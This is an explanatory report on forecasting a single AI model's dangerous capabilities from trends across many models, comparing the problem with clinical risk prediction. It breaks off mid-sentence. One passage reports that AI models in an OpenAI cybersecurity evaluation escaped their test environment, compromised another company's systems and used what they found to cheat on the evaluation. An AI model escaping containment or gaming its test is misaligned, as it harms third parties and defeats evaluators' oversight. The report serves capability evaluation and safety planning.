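# Validating forecasts of one AI model's dangerous capabilities from trends across many models

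## What is a capability forecast for a single AI model, and what is it used for?

A company training a new AI model may want to know whether the finished model will be able to break into a corporate computer network without human help. It cannot test this until training ends, but it has test results from earlier AI models, both its own and its competitors'. When its staff plot those results against release date or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), the points often fall close to a line. Extending this line, called a scaling trend, gives an estimate of what the new model will be able to do, called a capability forecast.

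Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes one such forecast. In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result on the software tasks of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. The task length at which the best models succeed half the time had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, so the trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and forecast 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for the next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.6.

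### Dangerous capabilities and how developers test for them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Developers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks cover ordinary skills such as programming or answering science questions. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers check whether a model could enable severe harm, for instance through autonomous cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or automated AI research.

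The two kinds of test can give different results. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm. In a biology study the article uses as an example, people without expertise who used a frontier AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using AI models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage laboratory work. A rising trend in biology scores is therefore not enough to forecast biological danger.

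Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, sorts developers' methods for assessing dangerous capabilities roughly by the effort they take. The least demanding is to compare the new AI model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model already judged safe. If that is inconclusive, testers examine particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. The most demanding method is to simulate a large part of an attack, with and without help from the AI model, and measure the difference. Comparing scores is already an inference from other AI models to the new one. The Forum considers it adequate when a model is far from any level of concern, but less reliable as the model gets close and the answer matters most.

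A capability threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance by a developer or regulator, that is concerning enough to call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy contains one for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation plausibly explains the change. A forecast alone can therefore trigger the threshold. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's investigation of the company, Cotra thinks it has already met it.

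Every test result also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting an AI model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. METR first tries a new AI model on a small development set of tasks, where its staff choose a scaffold, the program that gives the AI model its tools and manages its steps, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run each task in the main set six times. To test for dangerous capabilities, some developers also keep versions with weaker safety training, since an AI model that refuses a question scores the same as one that cannot answer it. Outsiders often find better prompts and tools in the months after a release, and the Forum suggests leaving a margin for this or giving test results an expiry date. A forecast of what an AI model can do is therefore incomplete unless it states how much elicitation effort it assumes.

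### The time horizon and the capability index

To track a trend over several years, forecasters need a scale that can still separate better AI models from worse ones as models improve. A single benchmark does this poorly because its scores stop at 100% and good models cluster near the top. Forecasters mostly use two scales that avoid this problem, at least for a while.

The time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure in 2025, used 170 tasks; a later version of the suite has 228. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest it relies on experts' estimates or on times from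 quality checks. It then runs the AI model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the logarithm of task length into a probability of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and h and b come from the fit. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. An AI model with a 50% time horizon of four hours then has four-to-one odds of success on one-hour tasks, which is a probability of 80%, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

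The two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long the tasks take a person; an AI model is usually several times faster on tasks it can do. The success rate at that length is an average, and results vary between tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

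Still, the trend has been regular. METR (2026) put the doubling time for the frontier at 196 days from 2019 to 2025. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months as of November 2026, with the newest AI models completing tasks that take a person about a working week.

A capability index condenses many benchmarks into one score per AI model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Its mathematics comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. Each AI model m gets an ability A, and each benchmark k gets a difficulty D and a slope s:

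expected score of m on k = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

An AI model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. Not every AI model has to take every benchmark. If one AI model has taken only old, easy benchmarks and another only new, hard ones, a third that has taken some of both puts them on the same scale, so an index can span years in which the benchmarks in use changed. The zero point and the unit are conventions, as with temperature, so a score of 150 means little until someone shows what AI models with that score can do.

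Two AI models with the same index score can also differ a good deal in cyberattack or virology capability, so a forecast of the index has to be converted before it becomes a forecast of a dangerous capability. That conversion can be badly wrong. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% time horizons inferred from index scores with figures that OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work. The inferred values were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam acknowledges the objection that the index may not be the ideal starting point for such a conversion, but a gap that large is still a reason to ask which tasks a forecast refers to.

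### Average, record or one named AI model

Forecasters can use the same data to predict the capabilities of the average AI model at a given scale, the best AI model at a given date, or one named AI model. People easily confuse these targets, and the forecasts for them can differ widely.

Suppose twenty AI models with about the same training compute average 140 on some index, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two thirds of them score between 135 and 145. Twenty results are enough to estimate the average to within roughly 2 points. The best of another twenty such models would probably score near 149, but any particular new model could score almost anywhere from 130 to 150. Now suppose a score of 146 represents a capability threshold. The average is clearly below it, and at least one of the next twenty models will very probably exceed it. The developer of a new model needs to know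 the chance that its own model will exceed the threshold, which is about one in eight.

Cotra forecast the record, which any company's AI model could have set, so the forecast did not predict how a particular release would perform. Record-holders are also a selected group, so a trend line through their results describes the frontier and not the typical AI model. METR warns that its published measurements do not include all of the most capable AI models, because it lacks the capacity to test them all.

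Measurement error affects the time horizon of a single AI model more than it affects the trend across models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people shifted single time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that moves all the points up together doesn't change the slope, but it can change whether one model is above or below a fixed line.

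### Why not wait and test?

A good test of a finished AI model is better evidence of its capabilities than any trend. Forecasts are still useful because tests come late and are sometimes inconclusive.

METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum says that testing bottleneck skills near a threshold takes a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings are worrying. Protecting an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft, or building filters against misuse, can take much longer. A developer that starts on safeguards only after a bad test result must either hold back the AI model or go without them. Forecasts can give developers earlier warning and help them decide where to focus testing. Some developers exempt training runs below a set amount of compute, and some watch benchmark scores during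 training for departures from the usual pattern.

Release is too late a deadline for some dangers. Misuse by people with few resources generally requires wide access, but an AI model that can act autonomously, or whose weights a capable adversary might steal, can cause harm before it is released. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. According to CSIS, the models reached the internet and compromised systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. This harm occurred during the test itself, so whoever sets up such a test needs some estimate beforehand of what the AI model can do.

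Some tests are also too easy to locate an AI model's limit, which requires tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it passes. The newsletter Understanding AI makes this point about Claude Opus 4.6. METR's suite has 19 tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures to bound the estimate from above, the 95% interval around its 12-hour time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small decisions in the analysis also start to affect the results. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the time horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier ones fell by less. METR came to label measurements above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

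In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. These seem to have only partly eased the difficulty of measurement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results, still describes measurement as increasingly difficult. The results look different on the new tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. When a test no longer separates a strong AI model from a stronger one, the trend from earlier AI models may be among the better evidence left, although its latest points are the least certain for the same reason. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members project such trends, advises treating the projections as indicative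 only.

### The parallel with medicine

Doctors have made a similar inference for decades. A clinical prediction model is a formula that estimates a patient's risk from their characteristics, for example the chance of a heart attack within ten years from age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. Doctors apply it to individual patients, though statisticians derive it from data on thousands of other people. Before relying on such a formula, researchers are supposed to validate it by checking its predictions against outcomes in patients whose data were not used to build it.

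They mainly check two properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the event happens. For example, among patients with a stated heart attack risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have one. Discrimination means ranking cases correctly, so that patients who have a heart attack tend to have had higher stated risks than those who do not. A formula can have one property without the other. Doubling every patient's stated risk, for instance, would keep the ranking the same but make the probabilities wrong. Likewise, a forecasting method that puts every new AI model at half its true time horizon ranks the models perfectly, but a developer who trusts it will learn too late that models have crossed each threshold.

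The quickest way to validate a forecasting method for AI models is a backtest. The forecaster fits the method to models released before some date, predicts the results of later ones and compares the predictions with the known results. A backtest takes an afternoon, but the forecaster may have already seen the results and unintentionally picked a curve that fits them. A prospective forecast avoids this problem because it is published before anyone has measured the outcome, but the forecaster then has to wait to check it.

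## How reliably do statistics about a group apply to one member of it?

Two clinical prediction models can both pass the usual checks on thousands of patients and still give the same patient conflicting risk estimates. Medical statisticians have measured how large these conflicts get, and they have argued for decades about what a single person's risk means. Both the measurements and the debate are relevant to predicting a particular AI model's capabilities from a scaling trend.

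### One patient, many groups

The heart attack risk that a doctor gives a patient is the rate in a group of people who resemble the patient on a few measurements. The patient also belongs to other groups, such as people with the same family history or people who exercise as much, and each group has its own rate. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. Hájek (2007) states the problem more generally in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, writing that the probability of an event can change depending on how we classify the event.

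Narrower groups are more relevant to an individual, but they contain fewer people. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of Sam, whose life insurer wants to know his chance of dying in the next 12 months. The insurer could match Sam with people of the same age, sex, smoking habits, diet and physical activity. If it kept adding characteristics, eventually only Sam would remain, and there would be no death rate to use. There is also little evidence that the rate settles at a stable value as the group narrows. Someone therefore has to decide where to stop, and two competent statisticians may choose different groups.

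In another of Dawid's examples, which is closer to AI evaluation, a student called Karl is about to sit a statistics exam, and we want to know his risk of failing. We could use the share of his other exams that he failed, or the share of other students who failed statistics. Both are reasonable, but they will usually differ because the first ignores how hard the exam is and the second ignores how able Karl is. If Karl could retake the exam many times, his failure rate over those attempts would be a third candidate. A forecaster predicting how an AI model will do on a benchmark has the same three options, and a capability index combines the first two.

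Philosophers disagree about how much the ambiguity matters. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it is not a problem, although one version of it troubles theories in which every event has a single true probability. Hájek thinks that accounts of probability as a degree of belief or as a physical tendency also face their own versions of the problem. A forecaster can leave that question open and require only that forecasts agree with what happens. But forecasts that agree with outcomes across a group can still vary widely for any one member.

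Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated over the year, and so is one who announces 100% and 0% on the right days. Checking only the odd days shows that the first forecaster is miscalibrated on them, because it rains on either all of them or none. Dawid describes a theorem that generalises this check. If two forecasters use the same information, and both stay calibrated in every subset of cases that this information can pick out, their forecasts must converge as cases accumulate. But the theorem holds only in the limit, so a forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of individuals and still pass the check.

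Real data leave more room for disagreement. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that two sets of forecasts can fit the data equally well in a large collection of groups and still disagree widely about many individuals. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that making many predictions at once eases the problem, although statistics alone cannot solve it for a single case. This helps an insurer with a million customers much more than a developer who asks about one AI model and has a few dozen earlier ones to learn from.

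### Chance and lack of knowledge

Even the best possible formula would leave some uncertainty about a patient, because two patients with identical values on every predictor can have different outcomes, just as two tosses of the same coin can. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, or chance. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the best formula. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) divides epistemic uncertainty into three kinds, all of which have counterparts in AI forecasting.

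Estimation uncertainty exists because the data are a limited sample, and another sample of the same size from the same population would have produced a slightly different formula. Larger samples reduce this uncertainty, and an ordinary confidence interval measures it. For a scaling trend, it is the uncertainty about the line's height and slope due to having few points.

Specification uncertainty, which clinical papers call model uncertainty, comes from the analyst's choice of curve, predictors and data. These choices can change an AI forecast a great deal. A five-hour time horizon grows to about 18 hours in a year at the older doubling time of 196 days, but to about 50 hours at the recent one of 3.6 months. A forecaster could estimate either doubling time more precisely and still not know which to use.

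Applicability uncertainty comes from differences between the new case, or how people measure it, and the data used in the fit. Another hospital may see sicker patients, or its laboratory may use a different test kit. Likewise, a developer may have trained its new AI model differently, or testers may give it better tools and more computation than its predecessors had.

### An experiment with 59,400 versions of one formula

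Barreñada and colleagues measured how much each kind matters for individual patients. They studied a formula for the risk that a suspicious ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps doctors decide whom to refer to a specialist cancer surgeon. Of 1,122 patients who had surgery at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, they set aside 100 as a fixed test group. Their preferred method was logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve like the one METR uses. It used six predictors: the patient's age, the tumour's diameter, its proportion of solid tissue, the level of the blood marker CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether small projections in the tumour had blood flow.

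The team then varied this method in ways another team might have chosen. They used 33 statistical specifications, some of which replaced logistic regression with methods that combine many decision trees. They prepared the data in six ways, combining two definitions of tumour size with three methods for handling missing CA125 values. They also took the training patients from one of three hospitals, in Leuven, Rome or Malmö. Together, these choices gave 594 ways of building the formula (33 × 6 × 3). The team fitted each of them to 100 random samples of patients, which produced 59,400 fitted versions, each giving one risk estimate for every test patient.

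They did this with training samples of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients. No hospital had enough real patients for the larger samples, so the team generated synthetic patients with the same statistical patterns. For comparison, they looked at 100 versions that all used the preferred method and the Leuven data and differed only in the random sample.

| Patients in each training sample | 400 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
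|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 95% range of a patient's risk, sampling alone | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Mean 95% range of a patient's risk, all sources | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Versions that reverse the majority decision, sampling alone | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Versions that reverse the majority decision, all sources | 12% | 11% | 11% |
| Mean discrimination (AUROC), all sources | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The 95% range is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of one patient's estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1. The decision is whether the estimated risk reaches 10%, a common threshold for surgery. Disagreement is the share of versions in the minority on a patient's decision, so its maximum is 50%, when the versions split evenly. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cancer gets a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and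 perfect ranking scores 1.

With 10,000 training patients, the range for a typical estimate was 4 percentage points wide from sampling alone, for example from 28% to 32%. With all sources of uncertainty included, it was 39 points wide, for example from 12% to 51%, and for one patient it covered nearly the whole scale from 0% to 100%. Having 25 times as many training patients shrank the sampling range by more than four fifths, but the full range by only about 15%. An analyst who fitted one version to a large sample would have seen only the sampling range.

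No single choice accounts for the total. With 10,000 training patients, changing only the specification gave a mean range of 0.18. For logistic regression, changing only the hospital gave 0.11 and changing only the data preparation gave 0.09. The hospital matters partly because patients differ between hospitals. About 23% of tumours in the Malmö data were malignant, compared with 37% in Leuven and half in Rome.

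The 59,400 versions varied in quality, though. Discrimination was steady on average, but with 10,000 training patients it ranged from 0.83 in the worst version to 0.98 in the best, and calibration also varied a good deal. Some versions used practices that statisticians discourage, such as reducing a measurement to "above or below the median". Discarding the weakest versions would presumably have removed some of the disagreement. But every version used the same six predictors, and real teams would have disagreed about those too. The researchers think they underestimated the full uncertainty. When they repeated the exercise with real patients and samples of 400, the mean range was again 0.46.

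### Practice effects and calendar time in heart disease

The same thing happens with formulas that doctors use every day, which are based on far more data. QRISK3 estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from records kept by British general practices. In *Do population-level risk prediction models … reliably predict individual risks?*, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2019) applied it to 3.6 million patients at 392 practices. The practices differed in ways that the formula leaves out. The disease rate varied from 0.4 to 1.3 cases per 100 patient-years, and the share of patients with no recorded body mass index varied from about 19% to 60%.

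Li and colleagues kept QRISK3's estimate for each patient and added an effect for each practice, which raises or lowers the disease rate of everyone registered there. If r is the QRISK3 risk and u is the practice effect, the new risk is

risk = 1 − (1 − r)^(e^u)

At an average practice, the practice effect u is zero and the risk does not change. Across practices, u had a standard deviation of about 0.17. Two standard deviations above the average, e^u is about 1.4, so a risk of 10% becomes nearly 14%, while two standard deviations below, it becomes about 7%. Among all patients with a QRISK3 risk of 10%, the 95% range of the new estimates ran from 7.2% to 13.7%.

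This changes the treatment that guidelines recommend for many patients, because the threshold in the study was also 10%. Of patients whose QRISK3 risk was between 10.5% and 11.5%, about 24% fell below the threshold once the practice effect was included. Of those between 8.5% and 9.5%, about 20% rose above it. Chance explains little of the variation between practices, because when the team simulated 2,000 datasets in which practices did not really differ, the standard deviation of the practice effects was only about 0.01. Yet including practice effects barely changed the usual measure of discrimination, which rose from 0.850 for QRISK3 alone to 0.852.

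Anyone who knows which practice a patient attends, and has records of enough other patients there, can correct the estimate and remove some of this uncertainty. If the practice is new, they can only widen the range. The same may be true of AI companies. If a company's AI models usually score above the trend, a forecaster can allow for that when forecasting its next one, but can't do so for a company's first AI model because there are no earlier models to go on.

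Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, found an even wider spread. They started with the predictors of QRISK2, the previous version, and added others in steps. Women with a risk of 9% to 10% under the first model had risks from 4.4% to 16.3% under the final one, again as a 95% range, while discrimination stayed between 0.86 and 0.87. Calendar time contributed most to the spread. The disease rate had been falling by about 4% a year, or a third over a decade, so a formula that pools patients from different years and ignores the date overestimates the risk for recent patients. AI capabilities change much faster, so misjudging their rate of change will produce a correspondingly larger forecasting error.

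Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that these models should provide a range with each person's estimated risk, even if a doctor does not always pass it on. They fitted the same kind of formula twice to data on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, once with 40,830 patients and once with a random 500 of them. To get a range for one patient, they used bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the original patients, repeating the whole fit on each, and collecting the resulting estimates. With the smaller dataset, one patient had an estimated risk of 24% and a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%, so the patient could be at low or very high risk, which the estimate alone would not show.

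Riley and colleagues give several reasons for showing the interval. It helps reviewers judge a formula, can lead a doctor to order another test when it straddles a treatment threshold, and can even change the best estimate, as they show with a decision about a prostate biopsy. They also note that intervals are wider for patients with rare combinations of characteristics, which an average over all patients would hide. A frontier AI model is nearly always such a case, since it lies at or beyond the edge of the earlier data. But these intervals mainly cover estimation uncertainty, which nearly vanished with more data in the ovarian cancer study, so they are best read as a minimum for the total uncertainty.

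### Can one person's risk have a margin of error?

Forensic psychologists have disagreed about whether such an interval is meaningful for an individual. Courts often hear evidence from actuarial instruments, which score offenders on a fixed list of items and give the rate at which earlier offenders with similar scores became violent again. One, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts people into nine categories. In the fifth, 41 of 116 people, or 35%, committed another violent act. The psychologist Stephen Hart and two colleagues calculated two 95% intervals for this figure, as Imrey and Dawid (2015) recount in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. The interval was 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual, and Hart's team concluded that the results were virtually meaningless for individuals.

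Both intervals came from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For a proportion p observed among n people, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the group, n was the number of people in the category. For the individual, Hart's team set n to 1.

Imrey and Dawid apply Wilson's formula to another result, in which 13% of 107 offenders reoffended. The interval for the group is 8% to 21%, and with 100,000 offenders it would narrow to between 12.8% and 13.2%. Setting the sample size, n, to 1 widens it to between 0% and 84%, but no real sample could produce this interval, because 0.13 of a person would have to reoffend. The formula describes how well a sample reveals the rate of the group it came from, and changing n does not make it describe one member.

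Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, had already raised this objection and added another. They asked what "individual risk" could mean, apart from the category's rate, if all we know about a person is their category. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, admitted that their procedure was improvised but kept their conclusion. They answered that anyone who rejects their wide intervals must accept that the margin of error for an individual is unknown or impossible to calculate, which they considered just as unacceptable in court.

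Imrey and Dawid agree that nobody can calculate it from such data, and they explain why with two imaginary populations. In one, every person has a 60% risk of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% never will. If two people are drawn at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the chance that exactly one does is 0.48, and the chance that neither does is 0.16. Larger samples don't distinguish the populations either. As long as each person supplies only one outcome, the data cannot show whether individual risks are all the same or as different as they could be.

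We could tell the two populations apart by observing ten people five times each. People in the second would do the same thing every time, while most people in the first would have mixed records. Doctors can learn a patient's own risk of migraines or epileptic seizures from that patient's history. For a single act of violence or a first heart attack, Imrey and Dawid say we can only have an "individualized" risk, meaning the rate in a group of people who resemble the person in question.

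Hart and colleagues were therefore right that there is no margin of error for an individual's own risk, but wrong to blame the instruments. The data needed to calculate one do not exist, so no other method, including a psychiatrist's judgment, could supply it either. Whether a court should still act on group rates depends on what that achieves across many cases, which wide intervals for individuals do not settle.

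Forecasters of AI capabilities can avoid much of this dispute because they usually predict something testers can measure, such as a time horizon or an index score. A prediction interval for the next AI model's score therefore has a plain meaning and can turn out wrong, whereas nobody can observe a patient's 20% risk of a heart attack, only whether the heart attack happens. The prediction interval must be wider than the confidence interval for the trend. Imrey and Dawid note that quadrupling a sample roughly halves a confidence interval for an average but leaves a prediction interval almost unchanged, because individual cases still vary around the average. The dispute returns when a developer turns the forecast into a probability, such as a one-in-eight chance of crossing a capability threshold, because seeing whether one model crosses it cannot establish whether that probability was right.

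### How AI models differ from patients

There are very few AI models. Barreñada and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 359 patients to estimate the ten numbers in their preferred formula. Fithian's reanalysis of time horizons used 26 AI models. A straight trend line has fewer numbers to estimate, but with so few models the estimates are still very uncertain. Narrowing the reference class to AI models of similar size, date and training method may leave only two or three. A backtest also has few later results to score, so a method can look well calibrated by luck.

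AI models are also related to one another, unlike most patients in a medical study, because developers build new versions on earlier ones and reuse data, code and training methods. Each model therefore adds less separate information. Suppose 24 models come from six families of four, and deviations from the trend within a family have a correlation of 0.5. A standard formula for clustered data divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation. The result is 24 / 2.5 = 9.6, so for estimating an average, the 24 models provide only as much information as 9.6 independent ones. A new technique that spreads through the industry can also move every family off the trend at once, and intervals based on independent errors do not account for this.

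For predicting one AI model, however, the most informative comparison available is often its direct predecessor, much as a doctor learns more from a patient's own history than from a national average. Surprises are still possible. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.5.

Selection mostly makes a trend across AI models a less reliable guide to any one of them. Medical researchers can try to enrol every eligible patient at a hospital, but AI developers decide which models to release and which results to publish. If a company drops disappointing training runs, its released models will be better than its typical run, and a trend through them will overestimate what a current run will produce. If it keeps its strongest models for internal use, the same trend will underestimate what it already has. Outsiders usually cannot tell which effect is larger,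 but the company can because it knows about its own unreleased models, though not those of its competitors.

The greatest advantage over medicine is that testers can run one AI model repeatedly on the same task and estimate its own success rate directly. Imrey and Dawid showed that this is impossible for a one-off event in a person's life. Dawid points out that Karl's confidence might rise or fall with every result, so his later attempts would no longer measure the risk he faced in the first. An AI model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier attempts avoids this problem. Testers can also change one thing at a time, such as the tools or the computing budget, and see how much the result depends on it. This lets them measure part of the applicability uncertainty.

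Evaluators learn more about an AI model by running it more times on each task. With METR's six runs per task, an AI model that succeeds 39% of the time would still fail all six about 5% of the time. Missing a capability this way is serious if one success is enough to cause harm, although more runs can make it much less likely. More runs don't correct errors that all the runs share, such as unsuitable tasks, wrong estimates of how long people take, or poor elicitation. Developers also can't run an AI model before it exists, which is when they most need a forecast.

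## How is a trend across many AI models turned into a prediction for one?

How forecasters predict a new AI model's capabilities depends largely on what data they have. Outsiders often know little more than the model's release date, so they have to rely on the results of other models. The developer can also train small versions of the new model first, or test the finished one on a thousand prompts and estimate how it will behave on a hundred thousand. Each method gives a central estimate, and the forecaster still has to work out how far the new model's actual result could be from it.

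### From date or compute straight to a score

The simplest method fits a curve to the results on one benchmark. Scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight line would sooner or later predict an impossible result. Forecasters use an S-shaped curve instead, the sigmoid σ:

score = σ(ax + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the release date or the logarithm of training compute, and a and b come from the fit. With this formula, the odds of success grow by the same factor for every unit of x. Suppose the best AI models solved 20% of a benchmark's tasks in January 2025 and 50% in January 2026. The odds rose from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four. The curve then gives odds of 4:1 (80%) in January 2027 and 16:1 (94%) in January 2028.

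Some benchmarks need limits other than 0% and 100%. On multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing scores 25%, so forecasters add a floor g and use g + (1 − g)σ(ax + b). Faulty questions can also keep the best possible score below 100%.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared this method with more elaborate ones. They fitted the curve only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored. When the horizontal axis was compute, a model counted as frontier if no model trained with less compute had outscored it. Their forecasts are therefore of the record score, not the score of a typical release.

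A later date does not itself make an AI model better, but it stands in for both growing compute and better training methods, and it is public. Companies no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models. Where the figure is known, it needs a correction, because developers often train a small AI model on more text than would be optimal so that it is cheaper to run. The same compute then buys less capability. Pimpale and colleagues corrected for this with a published formula for the loss, which measures how badly an AI model predicts the next piece of text:

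loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the AI model), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that earlier researchers had estimated. The team calculated the loss each AI model should have, then found the combination of N and D that would reach the same loss with the least compute, and used that amount of compute, which is about 6ND. This figure covers only the initial training on text, not later training or the computation an AI model uses to reason before it answers, so the team warned that their forecasts might be too low.

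The curve is also hard to fit early on. While every AI model scores close to zero, steep and shallow curves match the data about equally well, though they predict very different dates for reaching 50%. Many tests of dangerous capabilities start with scores this low.

### Through a general capability score

A new or expensive benchmark may have results for only a dozen AI models, while measures of general capability cover many more. Forecasters can use both by splitting the prediction into two steps:

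z = cx + d

score = σ(pz + q)

The first equation predicts a general score z from date or compute, and the second converts z into a score on the target benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the first equation to frontier models only. They fitted the second equation to all models, because they expected a given level of general capability to produce the same benchmark score whether or not that level was a record at the time.

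The team tried two general scores. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models and choose the one they prefer. The rating system, which comes from chess, turns these choices into one number per model. Elo ratings have no upper limit, but they are meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool. The other score was the first principal component of benchmark scores, a weighted average whose weights are chosen to make it vary as much as possible between models. It stops being useful once models reach the top of all the benchmarks in it. The principal component did slightly better in backtests, but the team used Elo for its published forecasts because nearly every frontier model has a rating.

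The forecasts also depended on how hard people had tried to get good results from the AI models in the data. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with the team's simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. The team therefore forecast two scores for January 2026, 54% based on its own runs alone and 87% when it included the best public results.

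Once a company has trained an AI model, a forecaster can measure its general capability directly and needs only the second step. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, developed this approach. They collected standard benchmark results for 77 AI models from 21 families. A family is a set of AI models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpreted these three as general capability, reasoning and programming. They write S for an AI model's values on all three and C for its training compute:

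S = θ ln C + ν

ln(score / (1 − score)) = β·S + α

The term β·S is a weighted sum of the three components. Each family has its own θ and ν, because some developers get more capability than others from the same compute, but all families share the same α and β. Two AI models with the same S should therefore do equally well on the target test, whoever made them. To make the result easier to read, Ruan and colleagues convert it into the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it.

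This worked even for GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI had not published. Ruan and colleagues left GPT-4's results on two tests of agents, which are AI models that take many actions in a row to complete a task, out of the fit. They then predicted those results closely from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. A developer could use this method when a test is slow or dangerous to run, provided that results from enough other AI models are already available.

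Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, wanted to predict a large AI model before anyone trains it. They assume that a few underlying skills determine the scores on all benchmarks, and that each skill depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

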